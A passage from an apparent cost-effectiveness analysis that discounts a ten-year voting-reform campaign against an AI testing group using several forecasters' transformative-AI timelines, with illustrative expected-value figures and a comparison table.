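The forecasts refer to different events, so we can't simply average the dates. Erdil, who has the latest median, still gives about a 20% chance that AI will improve itself rapidly and surpass every human expert before 2029.

Patel and Erdil have both moved their estimates earlier. Ord reported that Patel's older median was 2032 for AI that learns on the job as easily as a person, and that Erdil's was 2045 for the automation of all remote work. Patel changed position largely because AI had advanced so fast in mathematics. Kokotajlo's forecasts, by contrast, are now somewhat later than they were a few years ago.

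### A reform that takes ten years

Suppose the voting campaign starts work in 2027 and spends three years building support, as Bailey recommends. It wins in 2030, voters first use the new system in 2032, and after two more elections the legislature has changed enough to pass a better AI law, which takes effect at the end of 2036. If transformative AI comes first, we'll assume that the reform does nothing for AI risk. Its expected value is then:

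value if it arrives in time × chance that transformative AI comes later

Ord applies this method to writing a book. A book needs about five years to have an effect, and Ord thinks there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will arrive within that time, so the project keeps 80% of its value.

A reform that takes effect at the end of 2036, ten years from now, keeps 24% of its value under Kokotajlo's forecast and about 56% under Ord's. Kokotajlo's forecast implies a 28% chance during the current presidential term, 35% in the next and 13% in the one after, which ends in January 2037, for a total of 76%. Ord gives a 20% chance by early 2031 and a 50% chance by 2038, and a straight line between those points puts the chance by the end of 2036 at about 44%.

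The testing group's work also takes time, so we should discount it in the same way. In the table, we assume that its findings take two years to affect a release. We also use two invented figures from our earlier direct estimates: a win for the voting campaign would remove 0.05% of AI risk, and $1 million for the testing group would remove 0.005% in expectation. We assume that $1 million raises the campaign's chance of winning by 1.5 percentage points, the figure from the track record.

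| | Ord's forecast | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of transformative AI by the end of 2028 | 9% | 28% |
| Chance by the end of 2036 | 44% | 76% |
| AI risk removed by $1 million for the testing group | 0.0046% | 0.0036% |
| AI risk removed by $1 million for the voting campaign | 0.0004% | 0.0002% |
| Advantage of the testing group | 11 times | 21 times |

Without a discount for time, the testing group would be about seven times as good. Delay multiplies its advantage by 1.6 on Ord's forecast and by 3 on Kokotajlo's. These penalties are substantial, but we had far more trouble estimating how much a win would reduce AI risk. If a donor thinks a particular slow reform is ten times as good as the alternative before counting delay, it is still the better choice on either forecast.

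The assumption that a late reform does nothing is probably too pessimistic, because if AI transforms the world gradually, a better legislature could still help with dangers that appear in the later years. But ten years may be too short to change Congress, because senators serve six-year terms and each state can change only how it elects its own members.

### Why a slow reform might still be worth funding

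Long timelines remain likely enough to plan for. Even on Kokotajlo's forecast, there is about a one-in-four chance that transformative AI arrives after January 2037. Ord guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it would still be their best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines, because a person's best option is often several times as good as the next. Ord suspects that people who work on AI risk underrate projects that need five years or more, and thinks governments prepare too little for an early arrival.

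Ord suggests that by 2035 other companies may lead in AI, China may have overtaken the United States in chips, and high unemployment may have changed what voters want from regulation. A rule written for today's models could be obsolete by then, but honest courts and a competent civil service would still be useful. A later date therefore favours general improvement, which would also have time to work.

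However, Ord argues that direct work on AI does more good now than later, even if transformative AI is far off, because the field is likely to become less neglected. In PierreChuzeville's scenario, annual AI safety funding in 2028 is 3.7 times what funders expect to give in 2026. If the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion, a dollar given now does as much good as $3.70 given in 2028. For a donor who believes that scenario, this could be a stronger reason to give early than the risk of acting too late.

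Some general reforms are quick. Washington, D.C., voted for ranked ballots in 2024 and introduced them within two years. A government can rewrite its emergency procedures even faster if ministers agree. On Kokotajlo's forecast, a reform that took effect by the end of 2028 would keep 72% of its value, three times as much as one that took until 2036. But quick reforms are often small or local, so a donor would need to check whether they would affect anyone who makes decisions about AI.

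AI may also speed up reform. Legislative staff could use it to draft a bill, compare the bill with laws elsewhere and answer objections in days, and tools for forecasting and negotiation could help opposing sides agree sooner. Opponents would have the same tools, and AI can't bring forward an election or shorten the two years between Nevada's required votes. The systems that could help most would also arrive last, when there may be little time left to use them. A donor counting on this help should choose reforms slowed by difficult drafting or analysis, since AI will do much less to speed up a campaign that has to wait for voters.
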